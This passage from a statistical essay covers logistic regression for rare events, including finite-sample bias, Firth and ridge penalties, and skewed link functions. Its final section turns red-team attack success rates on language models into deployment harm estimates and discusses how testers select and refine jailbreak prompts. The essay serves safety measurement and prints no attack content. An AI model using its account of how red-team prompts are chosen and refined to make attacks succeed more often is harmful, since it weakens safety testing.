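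If such a model is right about the overall rate of 1% and gives some cases a probability of 1 in 1,000, their true rate would be about 3 in 1,000. The total can still be right because the cases with the highest predictions would be less risky than predicted. With about 150 events instead of 30, the average slope rose to 0.86. The queries that look safest to a model fitted to few events will therefore probably be less safe than predicted.

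### Adding a correction for uncertainty

King and Zeng also argue that analysts should allow for uncertainty in the coefficients. When p is small, it is roughly e^η, so equal errors in η above and below the estimate don't cancel out. Suppose the estimated probability is 1 in 1,000, but the true η is equally likely to be 1 higher or 1 lower. The probability is then either 2.7 or 0.37 in 1,000, with an average of about 1.5. To account for this, they first correct the bias in the coefficients and then add

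C = (0.5 − p) × p(1 − p) × v

to the resulting probability p, where v is the variance of the estimated η for that case. For rare events, C is about pv/2. With no predictors and ten events, v is about 0.1, so C adds 5% to the estimate, in addition to the 5% from correcting the intercept.

The Bayesian reason for adding C is that it averages the probability over plausible coefficient values, given one sample. But over repeated samples, estimates based on unbiased coefficients are already too high by about C on average, so adding C roughly doubles the bias, whereas subtracting C would approximately remove it. King and Zeng acknowledge this and still recommend adding C because it gave the lowest root mean squared error in their simulations, although it also gave the largest bias over much of the range. Ordinary maximum likelihood with no predictors needs neither correction, because the 5% loss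 from the low intercept and the 5% gain from the curvature cancel.

King and Zeng's most striking results come from comparing ordinary logistic regression with their corrected estimator on data generated from a logistic model with one standard normal predictor and a slope of 1. With 20,000 cases and 0.15% events, the two estimators differed by up to 1.8 percentage points in absolute risk and by 53.5% in relative risk. Neither figure measures how far the logistic regression estimates were from the true risks.

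The figures are also easy to misread. The 1.8-point difference is the largest over a grid from x = −5 to x = 5, and probably occurs near x = 5, where the true probability is 12%. A standard normal predictor exceeds 5 only about once in 3.5 million cases. King and Zeng report the relative risk at x = 1 versus x = −1 as a percentage increase, so a ratio r becomes 100 × (r − 1)%. The true ratio here is about 7.4, or a 640% increase, so a difference of 53.5 percentage points is only about 7% of the ratio.

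### Counting events

Arranging the reported differences in relative risk by the expected number of events reveals a simple pattern.

| Cases | Share of events | Expected events | Difference in relative risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.1% | 5.5 | 332 |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 11 | 173 |
| 500 | 2.8% | 14 | 128 |
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 22 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 28 | 63 |
| 20,000 | 0.15% | 30 | 53.5 |
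| 2,000 | 2.8% | 56 | 28 |

The difference is almost inversely proportional to the number of events. It is similar with 28 events in 1,000 cases and with 30 events in 20,000 cases, even though events are nearly 19 times as common in the smaller sample.

For this reason, Allison (2012) argues in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that analysts should worry about the number of events rather than their percentage. Twenty events in 1,000 cases are a problem, and 20 in 100,000 may still cause substantial bias, but 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty. A theorem in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) supports this argument by showing that, as rare-event data accumulate, coefficient errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of events. Adding only non-events therefore does little to improve the estimates.

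Recent simulations support this. In *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, Chang (2026) measured how often ordinary logistic regression became unstable, for example by failing to converge or producing extreme coefficients. With three predictors and about ten events, it was unstable in 1.9% of samples when events made up 10% of cases and in 1.7% when they made up 0.5%. With about five events, it was unstable in 8.9% of samples.

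Fits also become less stable with more predictors. With 20 predictors and about ten events, 80% of Chang's fits were unstable, and with 50 predictors all of them were. A common cause is separation, where some combination of predictors perfectly divides events from non-events in the sample. The likelihood then keeps rising as the coefficients grow, so there is no finite maximum likelihood estimate.

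### Firth's penalty and its side effect

The usual remedy for separation is a penalty that David Firth proposed in 1993, which also reduces bias in the coefficients. Allison suggests that a case could be made for always using it in logistic regression. But Puhr and colleagues show that the penalty makes the average predicted probability of a rare event too high, which is a problem for anyone who needs probabilities.

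Firth's method adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. This matrix measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients, and its determinant is largest when the fitted probabilities are one half, so the penalty pulls them in that direction. The score equations become

Σ (Y − p + h(½ − p)) xⱼ = 0,

where h is the leverage of a case, a measure of its influence on the fit. An analyst would get the same equations by adding two artificial copies of each case, one event and one non-event, each with weight h/2. Because the leverages sum to the number of coefficients, c, the procedure adds the equivalent of c/2 events and c/2 non-events.

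When events are rare, the artificial events noticeably raise the average predicted probability. With 500 cases, 25 events, and a model with ten predictors and an intercept, the penalty adds 5.5 events and 5.5 non-events. This raises the average from 5% to 30.5/511, or 5.97%, which is 19.4% too high. Puhr and colleagues found the same 19.4% in simulations of this setting in which the predictors had no effect. King and Zeng's recommended estimator doubles the excess to 38.8%, and it had the largest errors for individual probabilities in almost all the scenarios.

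Puhr and colleagues illustrate the problem with two groups. One has 100 people and five events, and the other has five people and one event. Here, Firth's penalty amounts to adding half a person to each of the four combinations of group and outcome.

| Method | Probability in the group of 100 | Probability in the group of 5 | Average over all 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.0% | 20.0% | 5.71% |
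| Firth | 5.4% | 25.0% | 6.38% |
| FLIC | 4.9% | 22.8% | 5.71% |
| FLAC | 5.2% | 16.8% | 5.71% |

The last two rows are corrections proposed by Puhr and colleagues. FLIC, or Firth's logistic regression with intercept correction, keeps the slopes from Firth's method but re-estimates the intercept by ordinary maximum likelihood, which makes the average predicted probability match the observed event rate. FLAC, the version with an added covariate, keeps the artificial cases in the data but marks them with an extra predictor. This predictor accounts for their 50% event rate, so they no longer raise the average prediction for the real cases. Both methods predicted individual probabilities more accurately than Firth's original, and Puhr and colleagues slightly prefer FLAC.

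The size of the problem varies with the data. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* reports simulations in which average risks from Firth's method had a relative bias of roughly 50% to 66% when separation occurred. FLIC and FLAC reduced this bias. Without separation, the bias was negligible unless events were extremely rare.

An alternative is ridge regression, which penalises large slopes but normally leaves the intercept unpenalised, so the average predicted probability still matches the observed event rate. It had the smallest errors for individual probabilities in 44 of the 45 scenarios that Puhr and colleagues simulated. But in the scenario they examined in detail, it strongly overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones.

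Ridge regression also requires a penalty strength, which is hard to choose from few events. Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *To tune or not to tune*, applied a standard tuning method to 500 simulated datasets of 100 cases. It selected the weakest available penalty in 42% of the datasets and the strongest in 38%. Fixing the penalty in advance, based on plausible effect sizes, gave more stable results.

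### When most samples contain no events

In a survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Melbourne, the estimated prevalence fell as statisticians added predictors to their model. Only 77 of the 4,799 blood samples had tested positive, so finite-sample bias was an obvious possible explanation. In *When Bayes goes bad*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with simulated data. As they added predictors, the estimated intercept fell further below its true value, especially in small samples. But the other coefficients erred in the opposite direction, and the estimated prevalence stayed largely unbiased. Kuh and colleagues traced the fall in the real survey to the way their Bayesian model estimated the test's false-positive rate alongside the prevalence.

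In their simplest simulation, with no predictors, very rare events and small samples, Kuh and colleagues report that maximum likelihood tended to underestimate the prevalence. The raw event rate is still unbiased, because large overestimates in a few samples balance the underestimates in most. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, about 67% of samples of 400 people contain no cases and give an estimate of zero. The rest give at least 2.5 in 1,000, and the average over all samples is 1 in 1,000. A Bayesian model with a weak prior overestimated the prevalence, because the prior put much of its weight on higher rates.

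This problem can be more extreme in safety tests of language models. At a true rate of one in a million, nearly every test of 1,000 random queries gives an estimate of zero, and the rare test with a harmful answer gives an estimate at least 1,000 times too high. An upper limit on the rate is more informative than either estimate. Chang gives the standard formula, in which the 95% upper limit after n harmless answers is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 in 1,000 when n is 1,000.

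## Do skewed links predict rare outcomes better in practice?

Skewed links sometimes predict better than the logit, but usually by a small margin, and the clearest improvements were for outcomes that were not rare. Two studies of outcomes near 1% report very large gains for skewed links, but other figures in the same studies contradict those gains. None of these comparisons measured relative error at very small probabilities, which is what matters for estimating rare harm.

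### What a wrong link costs

Authors who favour skewed links often cite a 1992 article by Claudia Czado and Thomas Santner. As Wang and Dey summarise it, wrongly assuming a logit link substantially increases the bias and mean squared error of both the coefficients and the predicted probabilities, even with unlimited data. The increase is larger when the true curve differs from the logit in skewness than when it differs in tail weight.

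A simple calculation suggests why. With an intercept and a slope, a logit curve can match the true curve at two points, such as where the true probability is 50% and where it is 10%. If the true curve is a probit, which is also symmetric, the logit then matches it at 90% too, but if the true curve is a cloglog, the logit gives 90% where the true probability is 99%.

Wrong skewness causes larger errors than wrong tail weight when both outcomes are common, but the reverse can be true when one outcome is rare. Where the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the same logit gives about 0.33 in 10,000 if the true curve is a cloglog and about 17 in 10,000 if it is a probit.

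The simulations in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (Cramer, 2005) gave a more reassuring result. Wrong assumptions about the noise hardly affected logit estimates of a predictor's average effect on the outcome. The two results are compatible, because the estimated average effect can be accurate even when the predicted probabilities at the edges of the data are wrong.

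Simulations by Wang and Dey show both patterns. They generated data in which about 70% of the outcomes were ones, using a cloglog curve for one set and a probit curve for the other. With 5,000 cases from the cloglog, the logit's estimates of the four predictors' average effects were all within 0.7 percentage points of the cloglog's, but its predictions for new data were clearly worse. Its deviance on the new data (minus twice the log-likelihood, so lower is better) was 55 points higher than the cloglog's. When the true curve was a probit, the logit's deviance was only 6 points higher than the probit's, while the cloglog's was 38 points higher.

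The GEV link did well in both cases, coming within 1 point of the true link in the first and 5 in the second. But a link can predict well in the middle of the curve while its tail remains uncertain. In the cloglog simulation with 5,000 cases, the 95% interval for the shape parameter ξ ran from −0.136 to 0.073, around a true value of zero. In the earlier exercise, where every curve passes through 50% at x = 0 and 5% at x = −1, the lower end of that interval gives about 0.05 events per million at x = −3 and the upper end about 870, compared with 281 for the true cloglog. The two ends differ by a factor of almost 20,000, even though the smaller class had roughly 1,500 cases.

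### The payments data

Wang and Dey's real data came from a large American company whose customers could pay their bills electronically or by traditional methods such as cheques. They coded traditional payment as 1. Electronic payment was the less common outcome but far from rare, making up 28.9% of the 15,175 transactions in the full dataset. They also studied a subset of 1,618 transactions by Midwestern manufacturers that leased equipment, of which 24.5% were electronic.

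In the subset, firm size was the only predictor, and the GEV link followed the data much more closely than the others. In one size group with 410 traditional payments, the logit predicted 472, the cloglog 463 and the GEV link 407. The held-out transactions from the same group included 42 traditional payments, and the three links predicted 49.7, 48.6 and 42.9, respectively. The GEV link did worse than the logit in the held-out group with the lowest rate of traditional payment, where 5 of 18 transactions used traditional methods. The GEV link predicted 9.4 and the logit predicted 7.2.

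For the full dataset, Wang and Dey held out 1,501 transactions. The deviance on these was 1,653 for the logit, 1,643 for the probit, 1,638 for the cloglog and 1,619 for the GEV link. The geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave to the outcomes that occurred was 57.7% for the logit and 58.3% for the GEV link. The improvement is small but probably real, since the GEV link also fitted the full dataset much better.

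The choice of link affected the estimated effects of some predictors more than this suggests. For example, the estimated difference between Midwestern and Western firms was about 11 percentage points under the logit link and 6 under the GEV link.

Wang and Dey then swapped the ones and zeros, so that the less common outcome, electronic payment, was coded as 1. This is how an analyst would normally code harmful answers. They compared the fits by the deviance information criterion (DIC), which penalises complexity and is lower for better models. These are its values above 16,000:

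| Link | Traditional payment coded as 1 | Electronic payment coded as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 759 | 759 |
| Probit | 733 | 733 |
| Cloglog | 661 | 815 |
| GEV | 447 | 517 |

With the minority outcome coded as 1, the cloglog performed worst of the four. Wang and Dey conclude that skewness in the wrong direction can be worse than no skewness. This is a reason not to choose a cloglog just because an outcome is rare.

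The GEV link still fitted best after the swap, with ξ at about −1.11. At that value, the fitted probability of electronic payment is exactly zero for any customer with η below −0.9. If this curve were correct, a logit would overstate the probability for those customers. More plausibly, the GEV link fitted most of the data well but the lowest probabilities badly.

Wang and Dey acknowledge the underlying difficulty that ξ controls both skewness and tail weight, and they suggest a link with a separate parameter for each. Statisticians have built such links, but their benefit is hard to demonstrate. *Parametric link modification of both tails in binary regression* proposes a two-parameter family but reports that only one-parameter families had significantly improved the fit in the real examples published until then.

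### Loan defaults

Credit risk is closer to the problem of rare harm. Calabrese and Osmetti (2011), in *Generalized Extreme Value Regression*, used the accounts of small and medium-sized Italian firms to predict which would default. They assembled samples with 5% and 1% defaulters and held back a tenth of each for testing. They concluded that logistic regression underestimates the probability of default and that the GEV model overcomes this.

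Their main measure was the average error among the firms that defaulted. In the 5% test sample, this was 0.42 for the GEV model and 0.87 for logistic regression, which means the GEV model gave the defaulters an average default probability of 58% and logistic regression gave them 13%. This measure rewards high predictions whether or not they are justified, so a model that gave every firm a 100% chance of default would have had a perfect score.

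The same tables allow a fairer comparison, because Calabrese and Osmetti also report how much of each model's total error came from defaulters. That share was about 4% for the GEV model and 52% for logistic regression. Dividing the defaulters' contribution by its share gives a total absolute error per firm of about 0.52 for the GEV model and 0.08 for logistic regression. For a firm that did not default, the absolute error is simply the predicted probability, so the models' average predictions can be recovered:

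| Test sample | Average prediction, logistic | Average prediction, GEV |
|---|---|---|
| 5% defaulters | 4.7% | 53% |
| 1% defaulters | 1.2% | 61% |

Logistic regression predicted about the right default rate on average, but the GEV model overestimated it by a factor of about 10 in one sample and 60 in the other. In the sample where 5% of firms defaulted, the GEV model's mean squared error was about 0.31, compared with 0.04 for logistic regression. Giving every firm a 5% probability of default would have produced an error of about 0.05.

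The GEV results probably reflect a failed fit more than the link itself. With all its slopes set to zero, the model could have given every firm a probability of 5%, and that would have had a much higher likelihood than predictions averaging above 50%. The reported coefficients therefore can't be the maximum likelihood estimates that Calabrese and Osmetti intended to find.

Later papers nonetheless repeat the claim. Calabrese and Osmetti (2013), in *Modelling small and medium enterprise loan defaults as rare events*, again list underestimation of default as a drawback of logistic regression and warn that it could be very risky for banks. Calabrese, Marra and Osmetti (2013), in *Bankruptcy Prediction of Small and Medium Enterprises*, cite that article for the same claim. They add that defaulters' characteristics are more informative than those of other firms, and that a symmetric link will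 therefore underestimate default. The first point may be a good reason to collect more data on defaulters, but the second doesn't follow from it, because the average predicted probability from a logit with a constant term equals the default rate in the sample used to fit it.

Calabrese and colleagues studied 50,160 Italian firms from 2006 to 2011 and report better predictions than the usual logistic model on new firms and in later years. Their model uses a GEV link and also replaces straight-line effects with smooth curves, so that a firm's debt, for example, can have little effect up to some level and a large effect beyond it. They found that the effects were curved, so the improvement could come from the curves, the link or both.

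Their GEV link is also the mirror image of Wang and Dey's, with the log-log as its central case. If a logit predicts too little risk for the safest cases, the log-log's steep low tail would predict even less, unless the estimated shape compensated.

### Deaths among the insured

Yin and colleagues fitted models with six link functions to life insurance records in which about 1.3% of policyholders died during a year. They trained the models on 127,777 policies and tested them on 18,254, which included 247 deaths. They report that the logit model predicted 19 deaths and the GEV model predicted 252.

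This is weaker evidence for the skewed link than it looks, because the logit figure can't be a sum of fitted probabilities. Deaths made up 1.35% of the training set, so a logit with a constant term should predict about 246 deaths in a similar set of 18,254.

Yin and colleagues' error figures also suggest that the logit's predicted probabilities did not sum to 19. They report a mean absolute error of 0.0251 for the logit, and the penalty term in their model comparison shows that they computed its fit on 18,254 policies. If the probabilities had summed to 19, the error could not have exceeded about 0.0146. An error of 0.0251 requires a sum of at least 211. The figure of 19 may instead count the policies whose predicted probability was above some cut-off, which would make it weak evidence about the estimated death rate.

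The logit also underestimated payouts by only 16%, far less than thirteenfold. It predicted $28.7 million in death benefits, and the actual total was $34.0 million. The GEV link predicted $43.6 million, which is 28% too high. The cloglog was 10% too high, and a skewed link based on the Weibull distribution came closest, at 7% too high.

The ordinary links also fit better by the reported likelihoods, although Yin and colleagues write that the skewed links did better. The negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 1,039 for the cloglog, 1,045 for the logit, 1,055 for the Weibull link and 1,153 for the GEV link. The GEV family includes the cloglog, so with the same predictors its best fit could not be worse than the cloglog's. Some of the gap may arise because the fitted GEV model left out the policyholder's sex and the policy's size, which the logit included.

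They also ran simulations, but these had too few events to separate the links reliably. One simulated dataset had 15 events in 1,000 cases, and the negative log-likelihoods of all six links were between 49.8 and 51.6. In another, with 12 events, the negative log-likelihood was 56.3 for the logit and 37.4 for the cloglog. That gap is hard to explain, because the two links had similar coefficients and give nearly equal probabilities when events are rare.

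### Changing the loss as well as the link

Agarwal and colleagues identified a technical reason why GEV models may fit badly. Fitting a model requires a loss function, which turns a predicted probability p and an outcome into a penalty. Maximum likelihood uses the log loss, which is −log p for an event and −log(1−p) for a non-event. Under the logit, both penalties are convex functions of η, meaning their slopes never decrease as η rises. The total penalty therefore has no false minimum where a search could get stuck.

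The GEV link can break this property. In Agarwal and colleagues' version, p = exp(−(1 + ξη)^(−1/ξ)). When ξ is positive and η is large, 1 − p is close to (1 + ξη)^(−1/ξ), so the penalty for a non-event is approximately

log(1 + ξη)/ξ.

This is a logarithm, which flattens as η grows. A non-event with a badly overestimated probability therefore has little influence on the fit, and the search can settle on the wrong coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues report that convexity fails for ξ < −1 and ξ ≥ 0.1, but by this argument it fails for any positive ξ.

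Their solution keeps the link and replaces the loss. Write the link as η = ψ(p), with derivative ψ′(p). The new penalties are

- for an event, the integral of (1 − q)ψ′(q) from q = p to 1;
- for a non-event, the integral of qψ′(q) from q = 0 to p.

In both cases, the derivative of the penalty with respect to η is p − Y. This derivative increases with η because p does, so the penalty is convex. The expected penalty is lowest when p is the true probability. The same method gives the log loss for the logit link and what Agarwal and colleagues call the GEV-canonical loss for the GEV link.

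Minimising this loss also gives the same equations as logistic regression, Σ(Y − p)xⱼ = 0. If a GEV-canonical model has a constant term, its predicted probabilities therefore add up to the number of events in its sample, as long as the model is fitted without regularisation, which shrinks the coefficients, and η stays within the range that the link allows.

However, relative to errors near 50%, the new loss gives less weight to errors at tiny probabilities than logistic regression does. Such a loss weights errors near a probability q by ψ′(q). For the log loss, this weight is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 250,000 times as large at one in a million as at 50%. For the GEV-canonical loss, it is 1/(q(−log q)^(1+ξ)), and the ratio is only about 25,000 when ξ = 0 and 5,600 when ξ = 0.5.

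### Results on twelve datasets

Agarwal and colleagues tested seven methods on 12 public datasets in which 2.5% to 35% of cases were positive. They trained each method on 70% of each dataset, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Their main measure was the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. The next table shows the scores for the four datasets with the rarest positives. The last column shows the score of a constant forecast equal to the share of positives.

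| Dataset | Positives | Logistic | Cloglog | GEV, log loss | GEV-canonical | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery | 2.5% | 0.0084 | 0.0088 | 0.0172 | 0.0084 | 0.0244 |
| Letter-A | 3.9% | 0.0079 | 0.0074 | 0.0313 | 0.0080 | 0.0375 |
| Car | 4.0% | 0.0266 | 0.0267 | 0.0296 | 0.0259 | 0.0384 |
| Glass | 7.9% | 0.0670 | 0.0744 | 0.0614 | 0.0649 | 0.0728 |

On Letter-A, a task of recognising the letter A, the GEV link with log loss was only slightly better than the constant forecast. The GEV-canonical method used the same link and scored about as well as logistic regression, so the loss and the search caused the poor result. A study that simply replaces a logit with a GEV link and finds a difference may therefore be measuring how well the software converged.

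GEV-canonical regression had a lower Brier score than logistic regression on eight of the 12 datasets, a higher one on three and an equal one on one. Its largest improvement was about 3%, and it did not improve the score on either of the two datasets with the rarest positives. With log loss, the GEV link beat logistic regression on five datasets and lost on seven, including the three with the rarest positives. The cloglog, the standard recommendation for rare events, beat logistic regression on Letter-A and lost on the other 11.

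These scores could not have revealed a bias in the far tail. If a case has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 and the model predicts zero, the expected squared error rises by only 0.00000001. A prediction ten times too high adds less than 0.000001. The scores are reported to four decimal places, so rounding would hide errors of this size even if every test case had them.

Agarwal and colleagues also measured calibration by sorting predictions into ten bins, each 10 percentage points wide, and comparing each prediction with the share of positives in its bin. The lowest bin holds every probability up to 10%, so predictions of one in a million and one in 20 are compared with the same average.

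This can penalise a perfect model. Suppose half the cases in the lowest bin have a true probability of 0.1% and the other half 9%, and a model predicts both correctly. About 4.55% of the cases in the bin would be positive, and the model's calibration loss would be about 0.002, roughly three to four times that of logistic regression on Nursery and Letter-A. A model that predicted 4.55% for every case in the bin would have a loss of zero.

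Agarwal and colleagues also ran an experiment with synthetic data, for which they knew the true probabilities. GEV-canonical regression had smaller errors than most alternatives, particularly with small training sets. The experiment used three distributions, with average event rates of 1.6%, 3.1% and 9.5%. None had a response curve of the usual kind, so every link was wrong. In the first two, the probability rose and fell repeatedly as a sine wave of the linear predictor, and in the third it took only the values 3%, 10% and 13%. Agarwal and colleagues also chose ξ by comparing predictions with the true probabilities of 500 further cases, but true probabilities are unknown in real applications.

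This was the closest any of these studies came to measuring tail bias directly, but it used absolute error. Predicting 2% when the true rate is 1% therefore counts 100 times as much as predicting 0.02% when the true rate is 0.01%, and 10,000 times as much when the errors are squared.

### A comparison from 2026

Tasdan's July 2026 study compares symmetric and skewed links for predictors that are directions, such as wind direction. Its case for using skewed links with unbalanced outcomes rests more on earlier literature, including a 2025 comparison by Dawotola and Tasdan on bioassay data, than on the new experiments.

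Tasdan simulated 500 datasets of 100 cases each from a logit model, so the skewed links were unlikely to fit better. Fit was measured by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. When the directions were widely spread, the AIC averaged 36.9 for the logit, 37.3 for the cloglog and 37.5 for the skew-logit. When they were tightly clustered, it averaged 23.8 for the logit, 23.6 for the cloglog and 27.7 for the skew-logit, whose extra parameter could not be estimated reliably from the data. About 11% of the clustered datasets were unusable, mainly because of complete or near-complete separation.

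The study also used real data on wind and rain in Macomb, Illinois, where rain fell on 44 of 103 days. Six links had AIC values between 61.83 and 61.91, so they did not differ meaningfully. The experiments show the drawback of adding a shape parameter to a model when the dataset is small, but they provide no evidence that skewed links predict rare outcomes better.

### Extrapolating to low doses

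Toxicologists also extrapolate from common outcomes to rare ones when they estimate the risk from a small dose of a chemical. A risk of one in a million is too small to observe in a laboratory, so they expose animals to much higher doses and extend a fitted curve down to the small dose.

Suppose half the animals develop tumours at a reference dose and 16% at a quarter of that dose. The table shows what follows if the probit, logit or cloglog of the risk is linear in the logarithm of the dose.

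| Dose relative to reference | Probit | Logit | Cloglog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 84% | 94% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/4 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 1/16 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.36 per million | 258 per million | 715 per million |

At a sixteenth of the reference dose, a group of 50 animals would have about one tumour under the probit and two under the cloglog, so it would be hard to tell from the experiment which model was correct. At a thousandth of the dose, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 2,000. The logit would understate the risk by a factor of 2.8 if the cloglog were correct and overstate it by a factor of about 700 if the probit were correct.

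Testing a higher dose would help distinguish the cloglog from the logit and probit, but it would not help in choosing between the logit and the probit. That choice matters more, because the logit and probit differ far more at low doses than the logit and cloglog do. At four times the reference dose, the cloglog predicts tumours in 47 of 50 animals and the other two predict 42, so a large enough experiment could detect the skewness. The logit and probit still agree at that dose to within a fraction of a percentage point.

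Knowing the mechanism could narrow the choice. If each molecule has the same small, independent chance of starting a tumour, the cloglog rule for repeated tries applies, with a coefficient of one on the logarithm of the dose. At low doses, the risk is then proportional to the dose. The cloglog in the table has a coefficient of almost exactly one, but animals that differ in sensitivity could produce a probit curve through the same two points.

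## Can red-team success rates be turned into deployment rates?

Red-teamers, like toxicologists, test under conditions much harsher than ordinary use. If an analyst has sampled cases by outcome, a simple correction recovers the deployment probabilities, but it needs the overall deployment rate as an input, so it can't be used to estimate that rate. An analyst can also multiply the failure rate for each kind of request by its share of real traffic and add the results, provided that the testers' requests resemble the users'. Both methods can give estimates that are too high or too low when prompts differ greatly from one another.

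### How testers select their data

Testers choose prompts they expect to cause failures. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of prompts or attempts that produced a harmful answer. This rate depends heavily on what they chose. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) covers 12 combinations of model and attack method, each with 60 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones in the same format. Success on the harmful requests ranged from 5% to 80%, and one model, Mistral-7B, produced both extremes under different attacks.

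That dataset balances harmful and harmless requests, but not harmful and harmless answers. At a 5% success rate, 60 harmful requests yield only three harmful answers. Selecting data by request, which is a predictor, needs a different correction from selecting by answer, which is the outcome.

Some selection happens before any prompt is sent. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) used four attacks from Garak, an automated vulnerability scanner, that had success rates above zero. That choice is reasonable for comparing statistical models, but these attacks will tend to have a higher average success rate than the scanner's full set.

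Red-teamers also adapt, dropping what fails and refining what works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that some prompts succeed on a single try only by chance, so the success rate can fall sharply when a prompt must succeed repeatedly to count. Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts once each, and every prompt has a 1% chance of success. They will keep about ten prompts, each with a 100% success rate in testing, but each will still succeed only 1% of the time in later use.

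Stopping at the first success creates a similar problem. If testers repeat each prompt until it works, and each try has a 1% chance of success, then dividing total successes by total tries gives about 1%. But averaging the prompts' success rates gives 4.7%, because a prompt that works on the first try counts as 100%.

### Correcting for selection by outcome

Suppose harmful cases enter a dataset with probability s₁ and harmless cases with probability s₀. Among cases with the same predictors, selection then multiplies the odds of harm by s₁/s₀. If τ is the share of harmful cases in deployment and ȳ is their share in the dataset, then

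s₁/s₀ = ((1−τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1−ȳ)).

Under a logit link, multiplying the odds by a constant shifts the intercept and leaves the slopes unchanged. King and Zeng therefore recommend a method they call prior correction, which fits an ordinary logistic regression and subtracts ln[((1−τ)/τ)(ȳ/(1−ȳ))] from the estimated intercept, where τ is the fraction of events in the population and ȳ is the fraction in the sample. Epidemiologists use it for case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't.

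Suppose half the cases in the dataset are harmful, so ȳ/(1−ȳ) is 1, and the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The analyst then subtracts ln(9,999), or about 9.21, from the model's log-odds. A case that the uncorrected model puts at 50% has log-odds of zero, so its corrected log-odds are about −9.21, which is a probability of 1 in 10,000. A case that the uncorrected model puts at 99% has a corrected probability of about 1%.

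| Probability in a half-harmful dataset | Corrected, if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Corrected, if it is 1 in 10,000 | Corrected, if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 per million | 11 per million | 1.1 per million |
| 50% | 1,000 per million | 100 per million | 10 per million |
| 99% | 9.0% | 0.98% | 0.10% |
| 99.99% | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |

The correction takes the overall rate, τ, as given and only distributes it among the cases. A small corrected probability is almost proportional to τ, so a tenfold error in τ causes a roughly tenfold error in that probability.

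One way to estimate τ is to label a random sample of answers from deployment. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 answers would contain only about ten harmful ones. The roughly 30% uncertainty in that count would carry over to every corrected probability, on top of any finite-sample bias in the coefficients. Such a sample also estimates the deployment rate directly, so the red-team data would only help show which cases are riskier than others.

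### Where red-teaming breaks the conditions

Prior correction requires the analyst to include either all the cases with a given outcome or an independent random sample of them. King and Zeng study wars, which suit this design because historians can list them in advance. Their data contain 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. An analyst can keep all 1,042 and discard nearly 300,000 peaceful observations with little loss. No such list exists for AI outputs, because nobody knows which answers are harmful until someone has judged them.

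King and Zeng also warn against selecting on the predictors differently for the two outcomes. Their example is a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without liver cancer. The two groups also differ in how inclined they are to see a doctor and get the right tests. A dataset that combines harmful answers from red-teaming with harmless answers from ordinary traffic has the same flaw, so a model fitted to it will partly learn to tell red-teamers from ordinary users.

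One solution for the cancer study is to take the comparison group from people who had the same test but turned out to be healthy. The results then apply only to people who get tested. Similarly, an analyst can take both the harmful and the harmless answers from the red-team exercise, but the results will apply only to queries like the red-teamers'.

Adaptive testing makes the selection ratio s₁/s₀ vary between kinds of prompt. Suppose testers are ten times as likely to save a successful prompt in one style as in another, but sample failures of both styles at the same rate. The estimated difference in log-odds between the styles will be off by ln(10), or about 2.3. Changing the intercept can't correct this, because the error is in a slope.

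A complete log of attempts is much more useful than a collection of successes because the testers' choices then affect which prompts are in the dataset, but not which of the resulting answers are kept. A regression can then estimate the failure rate for each kind of prompt, as long as its predictors include whatever guided the testers' choices. This is hard to achieve because testers often respond to details of wording that no predictor records.

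### Other links, and weighting

The plain intercept shift is specific to the logit, because selection by outcome multiplies the odds, whereas the cloglog works with −log(1−p). King and Zeng note that prior correction also exists for most other models but is easiest to apply to the logit.

Suppose the true curve in deployment is a cloglog with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at x = 0 and 1 in 1,000 at x = 1, and that harmful cases enter the sample at 9,999 times the rate of harmless ones. In the sample, the probabilities become 50% and 91%. A cloglog fitted to those two points gives 18% at x = −1, but the correct figure is 9%. Converting the odds back to deployment gives 2.2 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, and at x = −2 the estimate is six times too high. A logit with the usual correction is almost exactly right, because the logit and cloglog nearly coincide at the small probabilities in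 deployment.

An analyst who ignores the sampling can therefore get a worse answer from the correct link than from the wrong one. To account for the sampling with a cloglog or GEV link, the analyst should model the probability in the sample as rp/(1 − p + rp), where p is the deployment probability under the chosen link and r is s₁/s₀. The logit is more convenient for such data, but that isn't evidence that the true curve is logistic.

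Weighting is an alternative that works with any link. The analyst multiplies each harmful case's contribution to the log-likelihood by τ/ȳ and each harmless case's by (1−τ)/(1−ȳ). In the half-harmful dataset (ȳ = 0.5) with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 (τ = 0.0001), these weights are 0.0002 and 1.9998. If the model uses a logit link and includes a constant term, the weighted average of the fitted probabilities equals τ.

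Prior correction is somewhat more precise if the model is correct. If the curve is wrong and the sample is large, weighting can do better, because it fits the curve to the deployment population, while an unweighted fit takes its slopes from the artificial population that is half harmful. King and Zeng prefer weighting in most cases when τ is known, but they warn that the usual standard errors are then severely biased and need a different formula. Neither method can account for kinds of harmful query that the testers never tried.

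### From kinds of request to a population rate

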